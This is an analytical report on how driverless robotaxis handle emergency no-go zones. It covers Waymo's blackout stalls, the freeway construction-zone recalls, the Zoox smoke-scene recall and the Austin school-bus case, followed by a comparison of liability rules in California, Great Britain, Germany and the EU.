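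Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, nearly two per car. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, later wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, and KQED reported a similar number of "confused robotaxis", but both seem to have mistaken the number of stops for the number of cars.

The count of 1,593 stops probably overstates the trouble with dark traffic lights. The commission counts a stop if it lasts at least 120 seconds and the car cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo fairly objects that nobody can be certain the help was necessary without reviewing each stop, and that some stops had other causes, such as congestion or erratic human drivers. Whatever their cause, the stops still added to congestion that could delay an ambulance.

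Waymo explained the surge in requests in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a blog post published shortly after the blackout. Its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but some had first asked a remote assistant for confirmation. The company had introduced this check as a precaution early in its deployment, when its fleet was smaller. It had worked in smaller outages, but this time so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed.

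Waymo's explanation fits the queue model in the previous section. But neither the post nor the filing gives the number of requests, the number of assistants on duty or the length of the waits, so outsiders cannot calculate how many more staff Waymo needed. The cars ran without notable trouble for the first few hours, which suggests that a calm start does not show a company has enough staff for the rest of an emergency.

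More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. That leaves at most 63 stops, which matches the "at least 63" manual retrievals that SFCTA reports. A Waymo spokesperson gave KQED a slightly different count, saying that the company's roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and first responders moved two.

The DMV's new immobilisation reports would have covered at most about 4% of the 1,593 stops, because a stop counts as an immobilisation only if it ends in a retrieval or with a human driving the car. The share would probably have been even lower, because Waymo's retrievals included cars parked out of the flow of traffic. A robotaxi that blocked an ambulance for ten minutes and then drove away by itself would not appear in the reports.

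### Thirty-one calls to the hotline

The city's dispatchers called Waymo's first-responder hotline 31 times to get cars moved. Mary Ellen Carroll, the head of the city's Department of Emergency Management, said in KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* that the company had kept dispatchers on hold for long periods. One call was on hold for 53 minutes, compared with the 30-second limit that took effect the following July.

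At a hearing of the city's Board of Supervisors on 2 March 2026, Waymo apologised and attributed the slow hotline to the same surge in requests from its cars. The hotline was slowest when the city most needed it, because the cars' requests and the dispatchers' calls rose together, and this is a serious weakness for any system that relies on people to report closures. If a fire captain had phoned to close a street that evening, the message might have taken most of an hour to arrive, and the two-minute limit would have started only then.

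According to SFCTA, at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the blackout. In its January filing, Waymo declined to speculate about first responders' experience and mentioned only the two cars that responders had moved by hand. The accounts are compatible, since a company's logs may record where a car stopped but not which ambulance was behind it. A useful count of obstructions would have to combine the fleet's records with the city's dispatch records.

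Waymo has since added an internal alert that sounds when requests about dark signals rise suddenly, so that staff can react sooner. It has also given its hotline staff more training and introduced a way to handle the most urgent problems first. Marking the blackout region for the cars, as described earlier, is probably more effective than hiring enough people to answer every request.

The city's emergency management and fire departments send out "avoid the area" notices during emergencies and asked Waymo to connect these directly to its software. KQED reports that Waymo's representative could not commit to this at the hearing. Section 38751 does not require such a connection, since a company can comply by having an employee read each message and draw the area by hand. An automatic feed would save time and keep working when the phone line was busy. But it would pass on any mistake in the notice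 before a person could check it, so the company would need a quick way to correct an area after issuing it.

A geofencing message might have helped on the night of the blackout, but probably only if officials had sent it early. Directing cars at 6 p.m. to leave a third of the city would have sent hundreds of them through the same dark intersections that were producing the requests. Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. Under the present law, the parked cars would still have been inside the avoidance area. An official who wants cars to get out of traffic but not to leave the area would do better to say so by phone.

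### Remote staff and the Senate inquiry

The main public figures on remote staffing come from the inquiry that Senator Markey's office opened in February 2026. Waymo's figure of about 70 remote assistants includes only those on duty at any one time. KQED reported that the company "employs" 70, but keeping 70 on duty around the clock would take about 294 people working five eight-hour shifts a week, before allowing for holidays and sick leave.

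At the March hearing, San Francisco's supervisors questioned whether assistants in the Philippines could judge an emergency in their city. Waymo replied that the assistants' location had made no difference during the blackout. The company is probably right about delay, since transmission from abroad takes a quarter of a second, which is trivial compared with a wait of several minutes. An assistant who knows San Francisco might still recognise a staging area for fire engines more quickly, but no published figures compare the accuracy of staff in different places.

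The assistants on duty serve every city where Waymo operates, so the national ratio of one assistant to 43 vehicles is a poor guide to how many were available to the cars in San Francisco. SFCTA says Waymo declined to tell the supervisors its staffing ratio, how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic, or when it would have more staff for emergencies.

### NHTSA's letter to developers

On 8 July 2026, a week after section 38751 took effect, the head of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, wrote to developers of driverless systems. The letter (NHTSA, 2026) opens with support for the technology, but the agency's blunter announcement describes a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders. NHTSA had documented several vehicles driving into active emergency scenes or blocking ambulances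 and firefighters.

Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) adds that the letter criticised vehicles for failing to recognise flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Axios took Waymo to be the letter's real target, since the company was running driverless cars in 11 American cities. The agency planned to meet developers by the end of July to discuss solutions, according to *The On-Ramp* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Venable. The letter called for action but did not order a recall.

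NHTSA's complaint is mostly about marked zones, which the car must recognise for itself, while California's messages create sent zones. A fleet needs to handle both. In the first minutes of a fire, before anyone has had time to send a message, flashing lights and smoke are the only signs of a closure, and cars that relied on geofencing alone would drive into it. Later, a message can keep cars away, so that they don't have to approach the fire and interpret the scene before turning back.

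The agency's evidence shows that the problem recurs but not how common it is, because nobody reports how many emergency scenes driverless cars passed or avoided without trouble.

### What nobody has to count

Neither section 38751 nor the DMV's regular reporting requires anyone to count avoidance areas. An official total for the months since July 2026 will exist only if an agency or company chooses to publish one. A city's dispatch centre could easily publish a total for the messages it sends.

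The number of entries per zone matters more, and calculating it requires both counts. Three entries would be alarming for a fleet that had received 50 messages but reassuring for one that had received 5,000. Each entry also needs a time, because a car that was already inside when the message arrived, one that entered 30 seconds later and one that entered after an hour point to different faults. Only the last is clear evidence that the company's geofence failed. For each zone, a company could report when it received the message, when it directed the fleet, how many cars were inside at that moment, when the last one left and how many entered afterwards.

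False alarms show up even less in the records. A car that stops for a nonexistent closure and then drives on does not count as immobilised. California DMV also requires reports of hard braking, but only from test vehicles, on roads with limits of 35 miles an hour or more, and when deceleration exceeds 5 m/s² for at least half a second. A car that brakes for a nonexistent closure at 3 m/s², the rate used in the earlier examples, stays below that threshold. The new rules also abolished disengagement reports, in which companies had listed when a test driver took over or the system shut down.

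California DMV's deployment rules also allow it to request records of any safety issue, including interactions with emergency crews, and to demand a list of all incidents of the same type with video, coordinates and software versions. The DMV could use this power to collect records of every entry into an avoidance area. But the rules do not provide for publishing these records, and companies often resist disclosure. At a Public Utilities Commission conference on 9 January, Waymo cited trade secrets and refused to say how many cars had stalled, as Axios reported in *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later it released the figure of 1,593 stops, but reserved the right to keep similar data in its quarterly reports confidential.

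Public complaints cannot make up for missing fleet records. In January 2023, San Francisco's transportation authority objected to Waymo's expansion, partly on the basis of emergency calls about stopped robotaxis. The authority thought the calls represented only a fraction of the stops, because most came late at night, when few people are around to notice a stopped car, and because many people would not think to call 911 about one.

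No regular report covers how often supervisors judge correctly. An immobilisation report shows whether a remote assistant tried to move the car, but not whether a wrong answer from the assistant had caused the problem. The wrong answer about a school bus in Austin became public through the Senate inquiry. This may be the easiest missing information to collect, because Waymo already logs every exchange between an assistant and a car. An independent reviewer could take a random sample of 1,000 requests, watch the recordings and decide what the right answer would have been. If the reviewer found ten mistakes, the true error rate would probably lie between 0.5% and 1.8%.

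## Incident reports: three cases of entry and misjudgment

Nobody publishes a total of no-go-zone violations, but official files describe a few cases in detail. A company that recalls a vehicle or its software must send NHTSA a report on the defect, the events that revealed it and the planned repair. For a driverless fleet, a recall usually means a software update to cars the company still owns. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot order anyone to act, publishes its own findings. The freeway and fire cases below are based mainly on recall reports, which the companies wrote themselves, and the school bus case is based on the NTSB's account.

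### Waymo and closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. On 11 April 2026, one of its cars in Phoenix drove past a ramp closure sign and into a freeway construction zone, and on 19 April five more cars did the same. Waymo describes these events in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) and says the construction zones were planned in advance. A company safety committee began reviewing the entries on 20 April. It restricted freeway driving until Waymo had introduced measures including better awareness of closures.

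Those measures did not prevent the next group of entries. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a lane closure and into lanes where construction was under way. A Bay Area couple said their robotaxi had sped through a construction zone with police following, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. The committee met on 19 May and restricted freeway driving again, this time until Waymo had found and dealt with the root causes. On 8 June, the company's Safety Board decided on a recall.

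Recall 26E035 covers 3,871 vehicles, all the Waymo cars that could drive on freeways without a human. Waymo said the cars might enter construction zones and drive there at speed because the software wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the zone.

That "and/or" covers two different failures. A car may fail to recognise a row of cones as a closure, or it may recognise the closure but misjudge which danger is worse and steer into it to avoid, say, a drifting lorry. Fixing the first requires better recognition of cones and signs, while fixing the second requires changing how the software ranks hazards. Waymo doesn't state how many of the seven cars had each problem.

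The Phoenix entries are easier to classify. Waymo states that the cars did not recognise the signs, so the zones were undetected. But someone normally records a planned closure before any sign goes up, and a car with that record in its map could have avoided the ramp without reading the sign. Waymo does not state whether it had the records.

The remedy dealt with both routes. The report NHTSA received on 17 June mentioned only software improvements and "additional operational protocols", and Waymo gave the details in an amended version on 2 July. The new software recognises construction zones better, ranks them higher among freeway hazards and slows the car when it may be in one. It also responds better to emergency vehicles there. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned construction zones better and to make more remote assistance available after a car enters one.

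Slowing down makes remote assistance more useful. If an assistant needs 20 seconds to understand the scene and reply, a car travelling at 29 m/s covers 580 m of the work zone in that time, while a car that has slowed to 10 m/s covers 200 m. But if the software still classifies the closed lane as open and does not detect a possible construction zone, the car will neither slow down nor request help.

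Waymo began installing the update on 16 June and started returning cars to freeways on 25 June. By 29 June, every car capable of driverless operation had the new software.

### The autumn entries and the freeway ban

Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo's cars were involved in eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Potter gives that date in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* and reports that the next incident happened a day later, when a Waymo car tried to pass a police traffic break on Interstate 280.

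In a traffic break, one or more patrol cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can overtake. Police use it to clear debris or to slow drivers before they reach a crash, according to Hogan in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With*. The Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder to get past before the police blocked its way. A video of the encounter shows an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

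The road ahead of the patrol car was in effect a no-go zone whose edge moved with the car. It had no cones or fixed coordinates, so a geofence could have marked it only by moving too, as some of the geofences in the simulated quarry moved with machines. The software presumably detected the patrol cars, since the robotaxi tried to go round them. It seems to have treated them as slow traffic, which would make this a misjudgment, but Waymo has not released the sensor records that could confirm it.

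On 6 November, Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes" (recall notice, quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). On 9 November, three more cars entered lanes closed with cones. Rivers treats these as separate from the three entries on US 101, which would then be among the earlier eight. But the two descriptions are very similar, and if they refer to the same three cars, one of the dates is wrong. The date matters because only entries on 9 November would show that cars still entered closed lanes after the update.

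On 11 November, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The restriction applies to the company's permits for both commercial service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The department called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard" because cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. It said the US 101 entries had happened despite earlier restrictions and corrective actions, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026).

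The order became public on 17 November. Waymo suspended freeway rides in Los Angeles and the Bay Area, and also in its other freeway markets, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the company planned to continue testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car. Before its driverless cars return to California's freeways, Waymo must give the DMV evidence that they can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has set no timetable.

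Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November. Recall 26E086 concerns closed freeway lanes and covers 4,488 vehicles, including cars with the newer sixth-generation system. On 30 November, Rivers reported that Waymo had no permanent remedy yet and was keeping the cars off freeways in the meantime.

The other recall followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the car had followed the officer's directions, but then something temporarily hid the officer from view. Waymo had finished the update for this recall on 6 November. The collision illustrates a weakness of zones that a person marks by hand, which is that a car must remember an instruction to stay stopped after it loses sight of the person who gave it.

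Waymo replied that the closed-lane events arose in unusual circumstances and caused no collisions or injuries. It called them "largely isolated incidents" and described the recalls as standard steps in refining its technology. It also cites a 95% reduction in serious crashes compared with human drivers. Even if that figure is correct, it doesn't settle the DMV's concern, because a car that speeds past road workers without hitting them isn't counted as a crash. Waymo's description of the entries as isolated is harder to accept because they happened in two states, in spring and again in autumn, with a recall in between.

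### Zoox and the hidden fire

On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi drove into an active fire scene that was hidden by heavy smoke and not closed off by cones. The car braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote worker, whom Zoox calls a "teleguidance tactician", guided the car as it reversed. Firefighters then put out cones that blocked two of the three through lanes. Zoox, which Amazon owns, gives this account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026).

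Quartz (2026) places the event in Las Vegas. Barmann (2026), in *Zoox Recalls Autonomous Taxis After One Drives Into Active Smoke and Fire*, suggests a San Francisco garage fire on the same day as a possible location, but had no location from the recall report.

Zoox describes the defect as software that "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke", particularly at emergency scenes. The company does not state what the cameras and other sensors recorded or when the software first registered a problem. It also does not state whether the car braked for the smoke, for a fire engine that appeared through it, or for something else. The report leaves out the car's speed and whether any flashing lights were visible from outside the smoke.

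Speed is a serious omission because smoke shortens the distance at which the car can detect a hazard. The earlier speed formula limits a car that can detect hazards only 20 m ahead to about 9 m/s, or 20 miles an hour. The software can apply that limit only if it detects that visibility is reduced. If it doesn't recognise smoke, it may classify a grey patch with no visible objects as empty road.

The zone counts as undetected because the car was facing the smoke, which was a sign of the zone. There may also have been an earlier failure. In the version of the report that NHTSA received on 8 July, Zoox said it had strengthened its "existing measures" for avoiding active fire scenes. The company therefore already had measures for this, and they did not keep the car away on 20 June. Zoox does not say whether anyone at the company knew about the fire beforehand.

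Remote staff appear in the report only after the car had stopped. Quartz wrote that a Zoox employee "took remote control", but Barmann corrected his own article after a Zoox spokesperson explained that teleguidance differs from remote control. The recall report fits the spokesperson's explanation, which would make the tactician a remote assistant rather than a remote driver.

The tactician still had to make a dangerous judgment, because reversing could have put the car into a firefighter or across a hose behind it. The smoke that had hidden the scene may also have limited the tactician's view. Zoox reported no injuries, but it doesn't say how long the car stood in the scene, what the tactician could see, or whether a firefighter helped direct the car, so the good outcome is weak evidence that the decision was safe.

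Zoox told NHTSA about the event on 25 June and recalled all 105 vehicles running the affected software. It released an update on 15 July to improve how the vehicles detect and respond to heavy smoke.

Smoke was the car's only warning. The cones, which are at least a standard sign, went up only after the car had left.

### The Austin school bus

The third case is an unusually well-documented error by a remote supervisor. It did not involve a geofence or a no-go zone, but a supervisor could make the same error about a closed street.

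At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, stopped in the right lane to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. The street has two through lanes in each direction, an eastbound turning lane and no central divider, and Texas law required drivers in both directions to stop. It was daylight, and the weather was clear. An empty Waymo car approaching from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

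Three other cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed in the eastbound lane to the Waymo's right. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none of them crashed.

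The ADS had detected the conflict and stopped the car in the correct place. A person then misjudged the scene, and the software acted on that person's answer and drove the car past the children.

However, the car might have set off without the assistant's answer. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo described cars that stopped for a school bus and then moved off while the bus still had its lights on or its stop arm out. Waymo said it had finished correcting this software on 17 November 2025, eight weeks before the incident on East Oltorf Street. Without tests of the same scene, nobody outside the company can tell whether the car would have kept waiting if the assistant had taken another minute.

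The wording of the question may have contributed. It combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, and a "No" could have answered either. If these had been separate questions, an assistant who recognised the bus but missed the lights would have given one right answer and one wrong one. The software could then have compared the wrong answer with the images from its cameras.

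The NTSB has not explained why the assistant answered "No". The assistant may have seen an unclear or outdated image, misread the question or taken the four passing cars as evidence that the bus was not loading. The published account also omits how long the answer took and how many other requests the assistant had handled that morning. These details would help Waymo decide whether to change the interface, the training or the staffing. They also affect how to divide the blame between the assistant and the company.

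The car could have waited safely for a second opinion, since it was already stopped and the bus would leave within a minute or two, while a wrong "No" could have killed a child. A company could program its cars to accept one assistant's answer if it keeps the car stopped, but require answers from two before passing a possible school bus. The same rule would suit a car stopped at the edge of a fire scene.

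The NTSB's account, dated 3 March 2026, is preliminary and makes no finding on probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean 2027 at the earliest.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the earlier software recall had fixed the problem, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The query concerns cars that passed school buses after first slowing or stopping. The Austin car did this too, but because of a person's answer. If other incidents had the same cause, a software update aimed at cars that set off by themselves would not prevent them.

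According to Koopman, Austin's school district had asked Waymo to stop operating while school buses were running, and Waymo refused. He suggests using the bus positions that some online tracking apps provide. That would amount to a moving keep-out geofence around each bus, which would not depend on anyone seeing the bus's lights.

### Comparing the cases

| Event in 2026 | Sign available to the car | Main failure | Reported role of remote staff |
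|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix, 11 and 19 April | Ramp closure signs | Undetected | None |
| Bay Area, 18 May | Cones | Undetected, misjudged or both | None |
| US 101, 5 November | Cones | Probably undetected | None |
| Interstate 280, 6 November | Patrol cars weaving across the lanes | Probably misjudged by the software | None |
| Las Vegas, 20 June | Smoke | Undetected until too late | Guided the car out |
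| Austin, 12 January | Flashing lights and stop arms | Misjudged by a person | Gave a wrong answer before the car moved |

"None" means no role for a remote assistant appears in the published accounts, though one may still have spoken to a passenger or helped a car leave.

No row shows a car entering a zone it had no information about, but such cases may be common. If a car drives onto a street that a fire captain has just closed, with no message, cone or smoke to reveal the closure, the vehicle is not defective and the company has nothing to recall. Recall reports therefore overrepresent failures of detection and judgment. Entries into unreported, unmarked closures are more likely to appear in a fire department's complaints.

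The table is also a poor basis for comparing human and machine judgment. An assistant answered a question before the car moved in only one of these events, and the answer was wrong. Incident reports would not include cases where an assistant correctly told a car to stay where it was. The Austin case shows that human review can make an outcome worse, but not whether it usually does.

The sources also differ in strength. The NTSB had video from the school bus's own cameras, which Waymo didn't control. For the freeway and smoke cases, the most detailed accounts come from the companies, and both Waymo and Zoox left the cause field on NHTSA's form blank. Waymo gave a partial explanation in its description of the defect. Zoox described the defect and the sequence of events but didn't explain why the software missed the smoke.

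### From single events to rates

One well-documented event can prove that a failure is possible and show how it happened. It can also disprove a claim that a repair was complete. If three cars did enter closed lanes on 9 November, the update of 6 November had not solved the problem, no matter how many other closures the fleet avoided that week. But those three entries would not show whether the update made such entries less frequent.

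To calculate how often the cars wrongly enter freeway closures, an investigator needs to know how many closures they encountered. Waymo has published neither that number nor the freeway mileage between closures. Its vehicles had driven more than 170 million autonomous miles by June 2026, according to TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*. Dividing that by the 13 entries in the June recall gives about one entry per 13 million miles, but most of those miles were probably nowhere near a closed freeway lane, and public freeway rides had begun only seven months earlier.

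The 13 entries also happened on only three days, and they were probably not independent, because cars running the same software past the same cones are likely to make the same mistake. If all 13 are counted separately, a standard calculation puts the expected number, for the same amount of driving, between about 7 and 22, so the upper limit is about three times the lower one. If each day counts as one event, the expected number of such days is between about 0.6 and 9, and the upper limit is about 14 times the lower one. This clustering also makes the failure more dangerous than a low average suggests, because several cars may drive at the same road crew within an hour.

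The number of reported incidents also depends on who is watching. Koopman points out that most of the school bus reports came from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras, while reports from Atlanta relied on people who happened to see a car pass a bus. If bystanders record one violation in 20, then one video suggests about 20 violations. NHTSA reasoned similarly in late 2025. Because Waymo's cars had driven 100 million miles and were adding 2 million a week, it concluded that "the likelihood of other prior similar incidents is high" (Brady, 2025). That is a sound reason to request more records, but it does not show how often violations occur.

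Koopman estimates that Waymo's cars commit perhaps ten times as many school bus violations as human drivers do. A fair test would compare the two in the same city, using the same cameras, and count how many loading buses each group met. In the video from East Oltorf Street, five of the six vehicles that passed the bus were ordinary passenger cars, but the street carried far more of those than Waymo cars, so the video cannot replace that test.

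Counts before and after a repair can also mislead. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that most of the school bus incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo finished its software update in November 2025, but the total is redacted from NHTSA's public filing. If there were eight incidents in the eight weeks before a repair and 12 in the 24 weeks after it, most would have come after the repair even though the weekly rate had halved. Waymo responds that its cars have received no citations since March, but this may overstate the improvement, because a citation requires a camera or a police officer to catch the car, and schools are closed for much of the summer.

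Zoox reviewed its records and told NHTSA that the smoke incident was the only one of its kind, which is quite plausible for a fleet of 105 vehicles. But the software that missed the smoke on 20 June could also have failed to label smoke in the records of earlier trips. If so, Zoox would have had to search for another sign, such as sudden braking, and that search would have missed any car that drove through smoke without braking.

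## Who answers in law

A recall makes a company repair its software, but it does not impose a fine or compensate anyone the car has hurt. Suppose the robotaxi on Third Avenue stops at the cones, and a remote employee tells it to proceed. It enters the closed area, crosses the hose and injures a firefighter. Traffic law usually holds the driver responsible first, but this car has no driver, so lawmakers and courts have to decide who should be penalised and who should compensate the firefighter.

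### California: a notice to the manufacturer

In September 2025, police in San Bruno watched an autonomous car make an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket because there was no human driver (Rodriguez, 2026, *Driverless cars can now get citations; autonomous trucks get testing green light*). Since 1 July 2026, an officer who sees an autonomous car break the Vehicle Code or a local traffic ordinance can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer.

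The Code forbids driving over a fire department's unprotected hose, so an officer who saw the car do this on Third Avenue could issue a notice. A firefighter's account would not normally be enough. It is less clear whether a car could receive a notice merely for being inside an avoidance area, because the statute requires the company to direct its fleet away but does not expressly forbid the car to be there.

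The notice states the alleged violation, the time and place, and the licence plate, and confirms that the autonomous technology was engaged. An officer who stops the car leaves the notice with the car's registration papers. Under the California DMV rules, the manufacturer must send the notice to the department within 72 hours of receiving it, or within 24 hours if the officer asks for priority review because the driving appeared dangerous. Under the statute, section 38752 in FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code*, the 72 hours run from issuance, but the department may set a different period. Counting from receipt could matter if the notice sits in an empty car before anyone finds it.

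If there was no traffic stop, the officer must send copies to the department and the manufacturer within 72 hours of the incident. After a stop, the department depends on the manufacturer to report itself, and the California State Assembly found no clear way for police to check whether it has.

The notice has no set penalty. In comments on the draft rules, San Francisco's transport agency (SFMTA, 2025) pointed out that notices replace the fines and points that human drivers receive. Critics cited by Land Line, a trucking magazine, objected that the law does not specify what follows a notice, or what happens to a company that fails to pass one on. The statute also lets manufacturers contest a notice, and a notice creates no presumption that the car is unsafe.

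Others think the record itself can work as a sanction. Koopman told Rodriguez that a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a big company, and he saw some validity in the argument that "just keeping score" is enough to motivate such a company. Phil Ting, the legislator who wrote the law, expected the data to help the DMV adjust permits, according to Land Line.

The DMV's rules partly address the critics' objection. The department can restrict or suspend a company's permit for breaking any deployment rule, so hiding a notice would be risky. But no set number of notices triggers a restriction, whereas a human driver can lose a licence after a certain number of violations.

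A raw count of notices would also be unfair to large fleets, but the DMV now receives each car's mileage every quarter, so it could calculate notices per mile. The rule on notices does not require the DMV to publish these rates, and unpublished rates put less pressure on companies.

The remote employee receives no notice, but the DMV may refuse the company's permit application if an act or omission by an employee or contractor makes the company's operations unreasonably risky.

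The firefighter would probably sue for the injuries under ordinary California law, arguing that the assistant was careless or the software defective. An employer is normally liable for its employees' carelessness at work, but if the assistant works for a contractor, the companies may dispute which of them is the employer. The manufacturer could also argue that the dispatcher's message had left out Third Avenue. The manufacturer must prove that it can pay court judgments, through insurance, a bond or its own funds, but this requirement does not determine who is liable. For testing, the California DMV sets the amount at $5 million.

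### Great Britain: an entity and an operator

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* divides responsibility between two bodies. An "authorised self-driving entity" has general responsibility for ensuring that a vehicle can still drive autonomously, safely and legally. When nobody in the vehicle is in charge of it, a licensed "no-user-in-charge operator" has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. The remote employee on Third Avenue would probably work for the operator, though one company could fill both roles.

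The Act's definition of autonomous travel limits what remote staff may do. A vehicle does not travel autonomously if a person monitors it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving". A vehicle can still meet the definition if a remote assistant answers its occasional questions, but it probably does not if a supervisor watches every approach to a closed road, ready to brake.

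A vehicle commits a "traffic infraction" if it does something that would be an offence, or lead to a penalty charge, with a person in control. Nobody has to prove the hypothetical driver's intent. The government may then order the entity to prevent similar infractions, make it compensate road users, or fine it. These powers do not apply if the infraction was "wholly caused" by the operator's failure to meet a licensing requirement.

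The entity would find it hard to use that exception in the Third Avenue case. An assistant's wrong answer does not necessarily breach a licensing requirement, since even a well-trained assistant with a clear picture can make a mistake. Even if the operator had broken a training rule, the software also had camera images of the cones and drove past them. The infraction would then have two causes, and the entity could still be liable. The government could separately fine the operator for its own breach.

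A compensation order, which the Act calls a redress notice, can cover loss, damage, inconvenience or annoyance to road users. If the government chose to issue one, the fire brigade could recover the price of its hose without suing.

The Act also deals with a problem SFMTA raised in California, which is how police would interview remote drivers in another state or country. British officials could require a company to produce a named worker for questioning, in person or by video. The worker needs no connection with the United Kingdom beyond paid work for the company. A named worker who refuses without a reasonable excuse, or knowingly gives a misleading answer, commits an offence. Prosecutors generally could not use the worker's answers in a trial for another offence, which makes it safer to admit a mistake.

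However, enforcing this against someone overseas could be difficult, and the company satisfies the notice by taking all reasonable steps to produce the person.

The Act protects a "user-in-charge" from prosecution for how the vehicle drives itself, but a user-in-charge must be inside the vehicle, so a remote employee would not have this protection. The employee would need it only if a court considered approving a path to be driving.

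An older law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, requires the insurer to compensate the victim first if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then claim against whoever was responsible. The firefighter would not have to prove whether the employee or the software was at fault. Simmons & Simmons' *Liability to Licensing* (2026) confirms that the Act is in force, but the Act covers only vehicles the government recognises as self-driving.

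Most of the 2024 Act does not yet apply. The official text, updated to 12 June 2026, still marks the part covering the entity, the operator and their penalties as prospective. Ministers cannot authorise any vehicle until a statement of safety principles takes effect, and the statement was still a draft in September, according to *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) from ITS UK, a transport technology association.

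The permit scheme for driverless passenger services began on 15 May 2026, but without the section on civil sanctions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*. The same day saw the start of a power to require traffic authorities to supply information about their traffic measures, to be passed to automated vehicles. This could add planned closures to a car's map before the trip, but probably would not cover cones that an officer has just set down.

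Since January, the offence of tampering with a vehicle has covered self-driving software and the data stored with it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force*. Deleting a no-go zone from a parked car's memory might therefore be a crime.

Popa (2026) reports in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that London's first robotaxi service, which uses Wayve's cars on Uber, operates under private hire licences that require a human driver. Nobody had used the driverless permit route. If one of those cars entered a fire scene today, police would start their inquiries with the person at the wheel.

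### Germany: a named person with two powers

Since 2021, Germany's Road Traffic Act has required every vehicle with an autonomous driving function to have a "technical supervisor". Section 1d defines this as a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle from outside and approve manoeuvres for it.

The Act sets out much of the exchange at the cones. If the car could continue only by breaking traffic law, it must put itself into a minimal risk condition. The car then proposes a manoeuvre to the supervisor and supplies data. The supervisor may approve the manoeuvre only if the data are enough to judge the situation and the manoeuvre would not endanger road safety. If smoke hid most of Third Avenue, the supervisor should refuse.

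The car must also check any manoeuvre the supervisor gives it and refuse one that would endanger people, so a supervisor's careless approval does not excuse a failure in the software. If the cameras showed a firefighter kneeling in the lane and the car drove on, the supervisor and the manufacturer may both have failed.

The victim can claim from the vehicle's keeper, usually its owner or the company that operates it. Under section 7, the keeper pays for death, injury or property damage arising from the vehicle's operation, up to a legal maximum, even if nobody was careless. The main exception is force majeure, an extraordinary outside event, and a mistake by the keeper's own supervisor would hardly count as one.

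The supervisor can be liable as well as the keeper, but on a different basis. The section that presumes a driver to be at fault does not mention technical supervisors, so a victim who sued one would normally have to prove negligence under the civil code. Most victims would have little reason to try, because the keeper's compulsory insurance must also cover the supervisor and the same insurer would probably pay either way. Proof of negligence would still matter if the claim exceeded the keeper's maximum liability, or if prosecutors considered a charge of causing injury by negligence.

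### European Union: software as a product

The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still covers older products. A robotaxi that its maker operates but never sells can fall under the new rules, because putting a product into service includes its first commercial use.

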